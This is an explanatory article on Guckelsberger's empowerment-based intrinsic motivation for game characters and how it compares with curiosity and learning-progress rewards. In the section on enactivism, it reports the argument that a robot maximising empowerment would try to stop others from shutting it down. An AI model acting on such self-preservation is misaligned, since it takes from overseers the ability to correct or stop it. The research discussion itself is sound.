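# Christian Guckelsberger's case for intrinsic motivation as a basis for general agent behaviour

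## What intrinsic motivation and empowerment are

Intrinsic motivation is the drive to do something for its own sake, as when an infant throws every new object it can reach or an adult works through a crossword. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have tried to build versions of it into machines, so that a robot or video-game character has a reason to act without being given a task. One of these researchers is Christian Guckelsberger, who completed his doctorate at Queen Mary University of London in 2020. He is now an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland, where he leads the Autotelic Interaction Research group ("autotelic" means having its purpose in itself). He and several co-authors argue that intrinsic motivation can lead an agent, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, to behave sensibly in many different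 worlds without task-specific goals.

His main candidate for that motivation is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. In two systematic reviews in his doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, he found that earlier work on creative software and game AI drew on only a few kinds of intrinsic reward, and he took up empowerment as a little-studied alternative. Empowerment is now a standard option in the wider field, and a 2026 review, *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, lists it among the main formalisations of intrinsic motivation.

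### Task rewards

Most learning agents pursue goals set by a designer. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training software by trial and error, the agent observes its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats the process. Over many rounds, it learns the behaviour that brings the largest expected total reward. *Review of Intrinsic Motivation in Simulation-based Game Testing* (Roohi, Takatalo and colleagues, 2018), which Guckelsberger co-wrote, illustrates this with a maze. Finding food earns a positive reward and each move earns a small negative one, so the agent learns to reach the food in as few moves as it can. A reward that a designer sets for reaching a particular goal is called a task reward or an extrinsic reward.

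Such a reward has the designer's assumptions about the world built into it. If the food is removed from the maze and doors, levers and an animal that bites are added, the reward function still gives the same small penalty for every move, so the agent can learn from it only to stand still. If the agent gains the ability to dig through walls, the old reward makes digging valuable only as a shortcut to food.

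In their 2016 paper *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton raised this problem for non-player characters, the video game characters that the computer controls. Programmers mostly script these characters by hand or give them fixed goals. Both approaches can stop making sense when players rebuild the game world or software generates new levels and rules.

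### Two definitions of intrinsic motivation

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci gave the usual definition in 2000, describing intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, a 2008 paper for roboticists, Oudeyer and Kaplan start from this definition and distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal", which are often confused. A child who does maths homework because it may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but not an intrinsic one, because the homework is a means to something else. The child would be intrinsically motivated if they did it because they enjoyed the maths. By the same reasoning, a reward that a robot computes on board is not necessarily intrinsic.

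The psychological definition is hard for a programmer to apply, and Oudeyer and Kaplan add that sorting motives by their purpose can become circular. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, they propose a test that can be applied to code. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with each other, whatever those pieces are about. A robot that seeks surprising readings from any sensor is therefore intrinsically motivated. Seeking food to keep its energy level steady would not be an intrinsic motivation, because that reward works only if one channel is known to measure energy.

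Guckelsberger's papers use this test. In 2016, he and his co-authors judged that earlier game characters driven by hunger or a need for company were only loosely intrinsically motivated, since those desires depend on what particular sensors mean. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, including Guckelsberger, 2025) likewise characterises intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning by reward functions that do not depend on the task or on what the agent's variables stand for. The learning method can stay the same, but the agent computes the reward from its own relation to its world.

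Intrinsic motivation is attractive for changing worlds because it doesn't depend on what things mean, so designers don't have to write separate rules for different bodies. Guckelsberger and colleagues give the example of a curious mouse and a curious bird, which would behave differently with the same motive because their bodies and surroundings differ.

Empowerment fits the roboticists' test better than it fits Ryan and Deci's wording, because options are valuable for what one can later do with them, which sounds much like a separable consequence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, address this with biology's distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. Evolution may have favoured curiosity because curious animals left more offspring (the ultimate cause), but the animal itself acts out of curiosity (the proximate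 cause). An intrinsic motivation can likewise be useful across many situations without the agent pursuing any of those uses. Salge and colleagues accept that such a drive, being useful only on average, can reliably produce harmful behaviour in some circumstances. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv started from the same complaint about hand-made objectives, that somebody has to translate the task into a new utility function for every new system. They looked for a utility function that would be universal, meaning that the same formula applies to any agent, and local, meaning that it needs neither a long history nor knowledge of the whole world. Their companion paper from the same year, *Empowerment*, lists the observations that guided them. Sugar in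 its surroundings gives a bacterium more options for what to do next, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, is a good guide to who is doing well.

The three worked in the Adaptive Systems Research Group at the University of Hertfordshire. Guckelsberger wrote his bachelor's thesis in collaboration with that group, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), and Christoph Salge, who worked there on empowerment, later helped to supervise his doctorate.

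To turn "having options" into a number, Klyubin and colleagues describe the agent's life as a loop. The agent reads its sensor, chooses an action, the action changes the world, and the changed world determines the next sensor reading. They then treat the stretch from action to later reading as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it by perceiving what happened. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

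E = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

Here A is the action, S is the later sensor reading, and p(a) gives the probability with which the agent takes each action. I(S; A) is the mutual information between the two. In words, it is the amount by which knowing the action reduces one's uncertainty about the reading:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If eight readings are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits.

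The formula takes the maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions, which a light switch can illustrate. An agent that chooses "on" or "off" with equal probability, and sees the lamp respond correctly, sends one bit per choice. If it chooses "on" nine times out of ten, the average falls to 0.47 bits because the outcome is mostly predictable, and if it always chooses "on", it sends nothing. Its empowerment is one bit in all three cases, because empowerment depends on the best possible use of the switch. If faulty wiring makes the lamp do the opposite one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and if the lamp does the opposite half the time, empowerment is zero.

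Empowerment therefore measures potential influence. The agent works out how it could affect the world, but doesn't have to take any of those actions. In *Keep Your Options Open*, a fuller statement of the theory, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

### An agent on a grid

The standard example is an agent on a grid of square cells. It senses only its own position, and at each step it can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it was. Because the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent could end up with after n steps, where n is the lookahead. In open space the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, and walls reduce that number.

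| Where the agent is | Cells, one step | Empowerment | Cells, two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment compares the states its next action could lead to and picks the one with the highest empowerment. From a corner, a step along either wall raises its one-step empowerment from 1.58 to 2 bits, and a step away from the wall then raises it to 2.32. Moving further gains it nothing, since all cells away from the walls have the same one-step empowerment. With a lookahead of two, the agent moves further from the walls, because it can reach only 11 cells in two steps when it is one cell in from both walls, and the full 13 when it is two cells in.

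The last row of the table shows why the same agent avoids death without any penalty for dying. Klyubin and colleagues assume that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, which leaves one possible outcome and zero bits of empowerment. The agent has more empowerment in any position where it is alive, even the corner.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, so random noise alone does not raise it. If a cell moves the agent to one of 100 cells at random, whatever the agent does, its next sensor reading has 6.64 bits of uncertainty, but knowing the action removes none of it. One-step empowerment on this cell is therefore zero, the same as for a dead agent, whereas a crude reward for surprise would be high there.

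### Sensors, actions and lookahead

Empowerment depends on both the agent and its situation, so the same position can give different agents different amounts of it. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by adding a box to the open grid and calculating empowerment over five steps. Without a box, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that the agent cannot push blocks some paths, and the value near it dips to 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see it, the value close to the box rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, the value is again 5.93 bits everywhere. They used the same formula in all four cases, without specifying that boxes matter.

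An agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent perceives the effects. In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never notices any effect, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

The length of the lookahead also matters, since an agent registers only what it can reach in n steps. A longer lookahead is more informative but quickly takes much more computation. With five actions, there are 25 possible sequences over two steps and nearly ten million over ten, so Salge and colleagues developed a sampling method. The agent also needs a model of what its actions do. If the model is poor, an unexplored region can look just like a noisy one, and the agent may avoid a place worth visiting. Salge and colleagues raise this problem but assume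 an exact model in their own experiments.

Klyubin and colleagues also tested empowerment beyond the grid, on a classic control engineering problem. A pole is hinged on a cart, and a controller must push the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The designer normally specifies that goal, but here the controller chose whichever push led to the state with the highest empowerment over the next ten actions, and this kept the pole balanced. Empowerment is higher near the upright position, where many different outcomes are still possible, and drops to zero once the pole tips past a critical angle and will fall whatever the controller does.

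The empowerment formula doesn't mention poles, but the researchers had set the sensor to report only the pole's angle at the end of the ten actions, so the controller could gain influence only over that angle. Salge and colleagues observe that selecting part of the sensor input can focus empowerment on one aspect of the world. A designer who does this writes no task reward but still influences what the agent pursues. In the grid, by contrast, once the agent is clear of the walls, empowerment gives it no reason to do anything in particular. Coupled empowerment maximisation, the version that Guckelsberger and his co-authors used in games, gives the agent a reason to act by adding a second agent whose options also count.

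## Guckelsberger's argument and its tests in video games

The argument for using empowerment in games is that it still works when the game changes, whereas scripts and task rewards often stop working. If the game gives a character a new ability or moves a wall, the character's empowerment in each position changes, and so does its behaviour, without anyone writing a new goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore proposed in 2016 that intrinsically motivated characters would suit games in which software generates the levels and eventually the rules.

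The character's model of what its actions do also has to change with the game. This is fairly easy in a video game, since the character can use the game's own rules to simulate what happens next, whereas a robot has to learn its model from experience.

Salge and colleagues had already found some evidence for the argument in 2014. In a block world resembling Minecraft, empowerment alone led an agent to rebuild its surroundings, and what it built depended on its body and on changes in the world. They saw empowerment as one of several motivations that could complement each other. But their agent did not have to help anyone else. A game companion that maximised only its own empowerment would walk to the middle of the room and stay there while the player went on alone.

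### Coupled empowerment maximisation

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), introduced a way to make one agent's behaviour depend on another's options. For a companion and a player, the rule is:

chosen action = argmax over a of ( αC · E[own] + αT · E[transfer] + αP · E[player] )

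For every action a, the companion predicts which states could follow, calculates three kinds of empowerment in those states, multiplies each by a weight α and adds them up. "Argmax" means it picks the action with the largest sum. The companion can't know what the player will do next, so it uses an expected value, written E[...], which is an average over the possible outcomes.

The "own" term is the companion's empowerment, which gives it a reason to stay alive and mobile. The "player" term is the player's empowerment. The companion favours actions that leave the player with more options when αP is positive and fewer when it is negative. The "transfer" term, transfer empowerment, is the influence that the companion's actions could have on what the player perceives. It keeps the companion where it can be useful, which need not be near the player. For example, a companion may have more influence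 at a distant terminal that unlocks doors than at the player's side.

Earlier researchers usually designed helper characters to work out the player's goal and then plan towards it. Coupled empowerment maximisation skips working out the goal and assumes that more options help players reach whatever goal they have, which is not always true. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, accept that a win condition could conflict with empowerment, although they think that progress in a game usually increases it. For example, if players win a puzzle by walling themselves in, a companion of this kind would have a reason to knock holes in the wall.

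### The companion study

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton tested the rule in 2016 in a small dungeon game. The player and the companion take turns to move, shoot or wait in rooms connected by corridors, and enemies chase or shoot whichever of the two is closest. The researchers wanted the companion to keep the player in the game, to help and not hinder the player, and to preserve itself so that it could go on helping. They chose weights by trial and error, giving 0.2 to the companion's own empowerment, 0.3 to transfer empowerment and 0.5 to the player's empowerment, and used them in every scenario with a lookahead of two.

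A dead player has zero empowerment, so the companion shoots an enemy that is about to shoot the player, even if that enemy poses no threat to the companion. With αP set to zero, the companion ignores what happens to the player.

A corridor is a harder test because the companion has few places to go inside it. Its own empowerment is low there, so maximising that alone would keep it in the room. But when the player leaves through the corridor, the companion's transfer empowerment falls unless it follows. With αT at 0.3 or more, this outweighs the loss of its own options, and the companion follows. It also prefers to stand diagonally next to the player, where it is close without blocking the player's path.

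In the last scenario, the duties conflict because enemies threaten both characters at once. If the player would be hurt but not killed, the companion first escapes death, then kills the player's attacker, and later the remaining enemy. If the player has one health point left and would die, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player.

### Two repairs

The plain formula did not produce all of this behaviour. In many games, a badly injured character can run and shoot as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero. Injury therefore affects empowerment only if the lookahead is long enough to reach the character's death. The companion defended the player only if its lookahead was larger than the player's remaining health.

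The researchers fixed this by linking a character's health to its ability to act. An action now succeeds with a probability equal to the character's current health divided by its maximum health. A failed action has the same result as waiting.

A character with two actions, stay and move, has an empowerment of 1 bit at full health, because the actions lead to two different cells. At half health, half of its attempts to move fail at random, and its empowerment drops to 0.32 bits. The actions transmit the most information when the character tries to move two times in five, which puts it in the new cell one time in five. Its position then has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, but 0.40 of these come from the random failures, which leaves 0.32. At a quarter of full health, the same calculation gives 0.14 bits. Each injury to the player now lowers their empowerment immediately, so the companion acts before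 the player is close to death.

The other problem was that the companion sometimes fled from the player. When it averaged over what the player might do next, it gave "shoot the companion" the same weight as any other action, so standing in the player's line of fire looked dangerous. The researchers added a trust rule that makes the companion leave out any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero.

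They regard the link between health and ability as a shortcut that a longer lookahead would make unnecessary, but they consider some form of trust strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. This weakens the claim that companionship comes from the empowerment terms alone, since a designer has to add an assumption about how the two characters treat each other. However, that assumption isn't specific to any map, weapon or enemy.

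### The adversary study

Two years later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, gave the player's empowerment a negative weight. Their standard adversary had weights of 0.5 for its own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, with a lookahead of three. They kept the link between health and ability, and added lava, tiles that restore health, and turrets that fire when a character steps on a distant trigger. They changed the map and the characters' abilities but not the rule for choosing actions, so this study tests the argument from adaptivity more directly than the companion study does.

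In one experiment, the two characters stand on a platform surrounded by lava. An adversary that can only move and wait walks up to the player and gets in the way. If it can also push, it shoves the player into the lava and then blocks every route back to the platform.

The researchers next gave the adversary the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them when they were close to death. The player then had enough health to stay alive but too little to get back to the platform, which left them very few options. Keeping the player alive served the adversary's own empowerment, because it could still control a living player. When the researchers lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

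The adversary also adapted to other changes. When it could fly and shoot from a distance, and the player could only fight at close range, it retreated over the lava and came back to shoot once the player had turned away. In a level with turrets, it stepped on whichever trigger would make a turret hit the player at that moment. When the player came within reach, a healthy adversary left the triggers to attack directly, while an injured one stayed where it was and shot.

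Changing the weights produced different characters:

| Character | Own | Transfer | Player | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion (2016) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Follows and protects the player |
| "Opportunist" (2018) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Stays in its own area and shoots the player if they enter |
| "Daredevil" (2018) | 0.1 or 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 | Chases and shoots the player at its own risk |

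The paper gives two values for the daredevil's own empowerment, 0.1 in the main text and 0.0 in the figure caption. With either value, the daredevil gives much less weight to its own safety than the opportunist does, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

### How strong the evidence is

The 2018 paper won a best paper award at the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games, according to Guckelsberger's CV. In both studies, however, the researchers only watched what a character did in scenarios they had designed themselves, in versions of one small game. For the adversary, they chose the combinations of maps and abilities that changed its behaviour the most. The scenarios show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur on maps that weren't picked for the purpose.

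Another limitation is that someone must choose the three weights, even though the method needs no task reward. Guckelsberger and colleagues warned in 2016 that their weights might not work in other games. They suggested ranking the three kinds of empowerment instead of weighting them, or having software search for good weights by playing the game many times.

The adversary's model of the player is also crude. It treats all of the player's possible actions as equally likely, even walking into lava. Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed that future versions assume the player is maximising empowerment too.

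They also announced a quantitative study in which software would play the game instead of the experimenters, and they would measure success in the game and players' experience. Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, still described the two studies as qualitative in 2020. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis he advised at Aalto University, carried out part of the planned test. It covers 39,240 test runs on 120 maps with varying rules. A standard planning program played the game alongside characters with three different settings of the coupled rule.

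The player scored fewer points with a character on the setting meant to be antagonistic than with one that acted at random. The setting meant to help the player did not produce supportive behaviour like that of the 2016 companion, although the weights did change which actions both characters chose. This is the best available evidence on how far the approach generalises, and it supports the adversary much better than the companion. Since the player was a program, the tests do not show whether people would enjoy playing with such characters.

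His doctoral thesis also includes a study of empowerment with human players. With Salge, Jeremy Gow and Paul Cairns, Guckelsberger proposed calculating a player's empowerment in a level to predict how the level will feel before anyone plays it. They analysed what people said aloud while playing a purpose-built game and identified several experiences that empowerment might predict. The one most closely related to empowerment was the feeling that one's actions have an effect. The study was exploratory and did not measure how accurate such predictions would be.

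### The cost of computing empowerment

All of these characters look only two or three steps ahead, mainly because looking further takes so much computation. A character in the Minecraft-like world has 12 actions, so there are about 62 billion possible ten-step sequences. The earlier remedy was to sample sequences at random, which can miss the ones that matter most.

Salge and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with an agent on a small platform in a sea of lava. A narrow bridge leads to a much larger area, where the agent would have far more empowerment, but crossing the bridge takes one specific sequence of four steps. With a budget of 10,000 simulated steps, an agent that sampled at random set off towards the bridge in only 2 of 100 trials.

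Their alternative grows a tree of action sequences and uses more of the budget on first moves that have already led to new places. The best version also counted the places the agent passed through on the way and checked every possible last step. It chose the bridge in only 52% of trials, though this was a large improvement. The method assumes that every action has one certain outcome, so it cannot be applied directly to the companion and the adversary, whose calculations include an unpredictable player and actions that can fail.

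In work with the University of Hertfordshire, Tiomkin (2026) extended empowerment to groups of agents and showed how to calculate it efficiently. Empowerment led the agents to organise themselves in characteristic ways in two quite different simulated environments, one of which had two agents connected by a tendon.

### Whether the agent has values of its own

Guckelsberger has also defended a more ambitious idea, that empowerment could give an artificial agent values of its own. The idea draws on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains how living things make sense of the world in terms of what they must do to stay alive. In 2009, the enactivists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke objected that roboticists still give their robots a ready-made measure of good and bad. An animal's existence is precarious because, unlike a stone, it must keep acting to survive. Froese and Ziemke argued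 that things can matter to an agent only if its existence is precarious in this way, it produces and maintains itself, and it can steer away from whatever threatens it.

Guckelsberger and Salge argued in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016) that empowerment fits this account. An agent with zero empowerment can do nothing to recover, so zero marks the boundary of its existence. A battery reading would not mark this boundary, because switching off a robot can leave its battery full but always reduces its empowerment to zero. By keeping its empowerment above zero, the agent preserves its ability to keep doing so, much as an organism sustains itself. Empowerment also comes in degrees. On a narrow bridge in high wind, it is lower near the edge, so the agent can recognise danger before it falls. Guckelsberger and Salge add that a robot maintaining its empowerment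 would try to stop others from shutting it down.

They conclude that if an agent has a precarious existence, and if Froese and Ziemke are right, then the importance that empowerment assigns to things "represents genuine concern". They state that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious. Something else in the agent's design or surroundings has to do that.

An enactivist can reply that the games lack this condition. When a character in the dungeon dies, a rule stops its actions from having any effect, but the program that runs it is unharmed, and restarting the game brings the character back. The researchers even had to write into the game the connection between injury and weakness, which any animal has by nature.

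Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) make the related point in *The Problem of Meaning* that a statistical relationship between an organism and its environment isn't enough to make anything meaningful to the organism. They are discussing the free energy principle, a different mathematical theory of how living things persist, which they defend as a modelling tool. Empowerment is open to the same objection because it also measures a statistical relationship, between actions and later perceptions. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have struggled to build machines that produce and maintain themselves. One alternative they discuss is building robots that form self-sustaining habits, like a person's morning coffee, so that the robots at least have a way of life to maintain.

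Guckelsberger's later work is more cautious. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (2017), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton accept that a motivation can pass the formal test for being intrinsic and still reflect the designer's goals. They regard a precarious existence as the missing condition, and agree with Froese and Ziemke that even this might not be enough. The argument from adaptivity doesn't depend on resolving this question, since a companion that copes with a new map is useful to a game designer whether or not anything matters to the companion. But it leaves designers without a principled reason to prefer one intrinsic motivation over another. Guckelsberger and his colleagues ask, for example, why a given agent should be curious and look for new stimuli "instead of hiding in a dark room".

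## Curiosity, learning progress and task rewards as other routes to general behaviour

An agent rewarded only for correct predictions would do very well in a dark room where nothing changes. Researchers have proposed several rewards that would give it a reason to leave. Curiosity rewards an agent for learning about its world, and learning progress rewards it for getting better at something. An agent that has already learned a great deal from human-made data may not need these rewards, because it may explore when that helps it finish its task.

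### Rewards for learning

An agent can calculate its empowerment only if it has a model of what its actions do. Maximising empowerment gives it no direct reason to learn that model, but curiosity does. An agent that knows how its world works will also do better at whatever task comes later.

The simplest version rewards novelty. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define it by how rarely the agent has been in a state:

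novelty = −log₂ ( visits to this state / visits to all states )

A state that makes up half of the agent's past is worth 1 bit, and one that makes up a thousandth of it is worth about 10 bits.

Another version rewards prediction error. The agent predicts its next sensor reading, and the reward is high if it thought the actual reading s′ improbable:

prediction error = −log₂ p(s′)

Systems that work with images often use the distance between the predicted and the actual reading instead. Either way, the idea is that a wrong prediction shows where the agent has something to learn.

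Information gain measures the learning itself, as the shift in the agent's beliefs about how the world works:

information gain = KL( beliefs after ‖ beliefs before )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs stay the same. Suppose an agent thinks a lever is equally likely to open a door or do nothing. Pulling the lever once shows which is true and gives the agent a reward of one bit, while pulling it again gives no further reward.

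Learning progress shifts the emphasis from knowledge to skill. If C is the agent's success rate at some kind of goal, then:

learning progress = ( C now − C earlier ) / time elapsed

The attraction is that this reward produces a curriculum. Tasks that are too hard bring no improvement, and neither do tasks the agent has mastered, so it practises what lies between. Lintunen and colleagues describe a system called CURIOUS, in which an agent learns to move cubes with a robotic arm. It sorts its goals into N groups and chooses group i with this probability:

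p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / Σ |LP(j)|

LP(i) is the learning progress in group i, and ε is a small number that gives every group some chance of being chosen. Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are three groups. The agent's success rate has risen from 20% to 50% in the first, stayed at zero in the second and fallen from 95% to 85% in the third. The agent will then choose the first group 71% of the time, the second 3% and the third 26%. Because the formula uses the absolute value, the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.

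### A screen of random noise

These rewards differ when part of the world is random. One example is a screen that shows one of 100 pictures at each step, chosen at random whatever the agent does. Researchers call this the "noisy TV problem".

| Reward | Value for an agent that keeps watching |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Stays at about 6.64 bits |
| Prediction error | Stays at about 6.64 bits |
| Information gain | Falls towards zero |
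| Learning progress | About zero |
| Empowerment | Zero |

Even a perfect model can give each picture only a 1% chance, so the prediction error never shrinks and the agent always has a reason to watch. Novelty has the same fault here, since each picture makes up only a hundredth of what the agent has seen. An ideal information-gain agent loses interest, because one more picture shifts its beliefs by less than a tenth of a bit after 1,000 pictures and by less than a hundredth after 10,000. Learning progress is about zero because the agent's predictions stop improving, and empowerment is zero, as it was on the random cell in the grid.

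Empowerment has the opposite weakness. The untried lever is worth one bit to an information-gain agent, but it adds nothing to an agent's calculated empowerment until the agent's model includes the door. Empowerment also gives an agent with many options no reason to use them, as on the open grid.

### Exchanging one drive for another

A fair comparison of drives needs agents that differ only in their drive. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) worked out the mathematics for this in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*. They started from active inference, an account of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed from the free energy principle. Active inference combines learning, the choice of actions and the drive in a single calculation. Biehl and colleagues separated these three parts so that other drives could replace Friston's, which had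 seemed to be the only one that would fit.

They use the same loop of sensing and acting as Klyubin and colleagues, but give the agent a memory of its past readings and actions. The agent uses this memory to predict what would probably follow from each possible sequence of future actions. The predictions cover its future readings, the hidden state of the environment and the environment's unknown rules, written Θ. An intrinsic motivation is any function that takes these predictions and a sequence of actions and returns a number. The agent can take the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, observe the result and start again.

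To change the drive, one replaces that function and leaves the rest alone:

- Knowledge seeking uses I(future readings; Θ), the amount that the readings would reveal about the rules. This is information gain, calculated in advance.
- Predictive information uses I(the next k readings; the k readings after those). It is zero in a dark room, where readings never vary, and also on the noise screen, where earlier pictures give no clue to later ones.
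- Empowerment uses max I(later actions; final reading). The agent chooses its first few actions so that the ones after them could have the most influence.

The drives overlap, since a later version of Friston's formula contains a term identical to the one for knowledge seeking. Biehl and colleagues found no reason in principle why active inference should work only with Friston's drive.

The framework assumes that a drive depends only on the agent's current model and not directly on its past readings and actions. Learning progress compares present performance with past performance, so it would seem to need an extra record. The framework does not rank the drives. Empowerment, Guckelsberger's main candidate elsewhere, is one option among several, and the paper leaves comparisons of the resulting behaviour to later studies.

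### Curiosity and empowerment in the same worlds

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu made such a comparison in 2025. Their main test world is a grid with walls, lava that ends the episode and ice on which the agent slips at random. The agent starts in a corner room with a narrow exit past lava. From there it can reach a larger area by a short cut over the ice or by a longer, reliable route.

They first gave the agent its position and the direction it faced as a ready-made description of each state, and let it learn the effects of its actions by counting. They tested each drive in five runs of 10,000 steps. The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept investigating the ice and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent never died, but it also never left its starting state.

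The set-up explains much of this failure. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and Mantiuk and colleagues calculated empowerment only one step ahead. On ordinary floor, these actions lead to three different results, even when the agent faces a wall and stepping forward leaves it in place. Empowerment is therefore 1.58 bits on every ordinary floor cell the agent knows. For a cell where it has not yet tried anything, its model predicts the same spread of outcomes for every action, so empowerment is zero and the cell looks worse than the one the agent is on. A longer lookahead would distinguish open floor from corners, but it would not remove the penalty on unknown cells.

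Adding the two rewards worked better than using either alone. The agent with both rewards explored most of the map and avoided uncontrollable areas once it had recognised them, which gave it a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

The researchers then used Dreamer, a system that learns a compressed model of the world from images. With empowerment alone, it explored the whole starting room but still didn't get through the exit. Combining the rewards helped less than before. In a further experiment, Dreamer trained on intrinsic rewards alone in four kinds of grid, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. It then had to earn task rewards in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable worlds, and empowerment prepared it better for random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as either alone.

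In the harmless random grid, the information-gain agent fixated on randomly moving walls and rarely reached the goal, which contradicts the simple account of the noise screen. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often fails to distinguish what an agent could learn from what is unlearnable. For Dreamer, however, they had to use a substitute formula, which measures how far an observation shifts the agent's estimate of the current state. On a noise screen, that estimate shifts as much at the thousandth picture as at the first. The result is a reason for caution about the approximations that large systems need, but it doesn't refute the ideal measure.

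Although the study used only small grids and short-horizon empowerment, it supports the view that any single drive has limits. Empowerment helped agents identify safe positions but was much less useful for deciding what to find out.

### Four kinds of competence

Mantiuk and colleagues treat empowerment as a measure of competence, the drive to master one's surroundings. In Self-Determination Theory, Deci and Ryan's psychological theory, competence is a single basic need. Lintunen, Ady, Deterding and Guckelsberger argue that the word covers several things. In an earlier analysis, they found four distinct meanings in the theory's own texts, and they now match each one to rewards from reinforcement learning.

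| Facet of competence | What the person observes | Example of a matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Their action had consequences | Size of the change after an action, reduced for familiar results |
| Skill use | A chance to use a skill, or a skill in use | How well the outcome identifies the skill that produced it |
| Task performance | They did well at something that takes skill | Closeness to a goal the agent set itself |
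| Capacity growth | Their skills became stronger or more numerous | Learning progress |

One might expect empowerment to belong with effectance, since both concern the effects of actions. Lintunen and colleagues bring it in under skill use, through a method called Variational Intrinsic Control. The agent picks a skill g in a starting state s₀, follows it to an end state s, and receives this reward:

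reward = log₂ q(g | s₀, s) − log₂ p(g | s₀)

Here p is the probability that the agent picks that skill, and q is the probability that an observer of the start and end states would assign to it. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 3 bits if they all lead to different places and zero if they all lead to the same place. This is an estimate of empowerment, with whole skills in place of single actions.

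Effectance, unlike empowerment, depends on changes that actually happen. An agent that stands still in the middle of a room and never uses its options therefore gets no effectance reward, however high its empowerment.

Learning progress comes closest to a single formula for all four facets of competence. Lintunen and colleagues use it for choosing which skill to exercise, finding tasks of the right difficulty and rewarding improvement. But they find it unclear how effectance, doing well at a chosen task and widening one's range of skills relate to each other or to the rest. Their matches between facets and formulas are examples, not a complete list, and the researchers call for tests on people and machines. Even so, this later work of Guckelsberger's makes a single general drive harder to defend and points towards a family of drives. If "competence" can mean several rewards that lead to different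 behaviour, a designer who wants a competent agent still has to decide which kind to reward.

### Adding curiosity to a task reward

Most engineers use intrinsic rewards to supplement a task reward. In a game, the task reward may arrive only at the end, and a bonus for exploring helps the agent reach it for the first time. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) studied how such a bonus affects the behaviour the agent finally learns.

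The researchers used five small grid maps in which the agent must reach a goal or open doors in the right order. One agent received only the task reward. Others also received a bonus for rarely visited states, for varied actions or for prediction error. Three more each combined one of these bonuses with a correction that, in theory, leaves the best strategy unchanged. The researchers trained every combination ten times, but they didn't test empowerment.

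The bonuses often helped. On a map with a key and a locked door, the agent without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while agents rewarded for rare states or prediction error learned the task reliably. On a larger version of that map, only agents with the rare-state bonus succeeded, in four of ten runs without the correction and six with it. But on a map with four rooms, all three uncorrected bonuses lowered the average task reward, apparently because they distracted the agent from looking for the goal.

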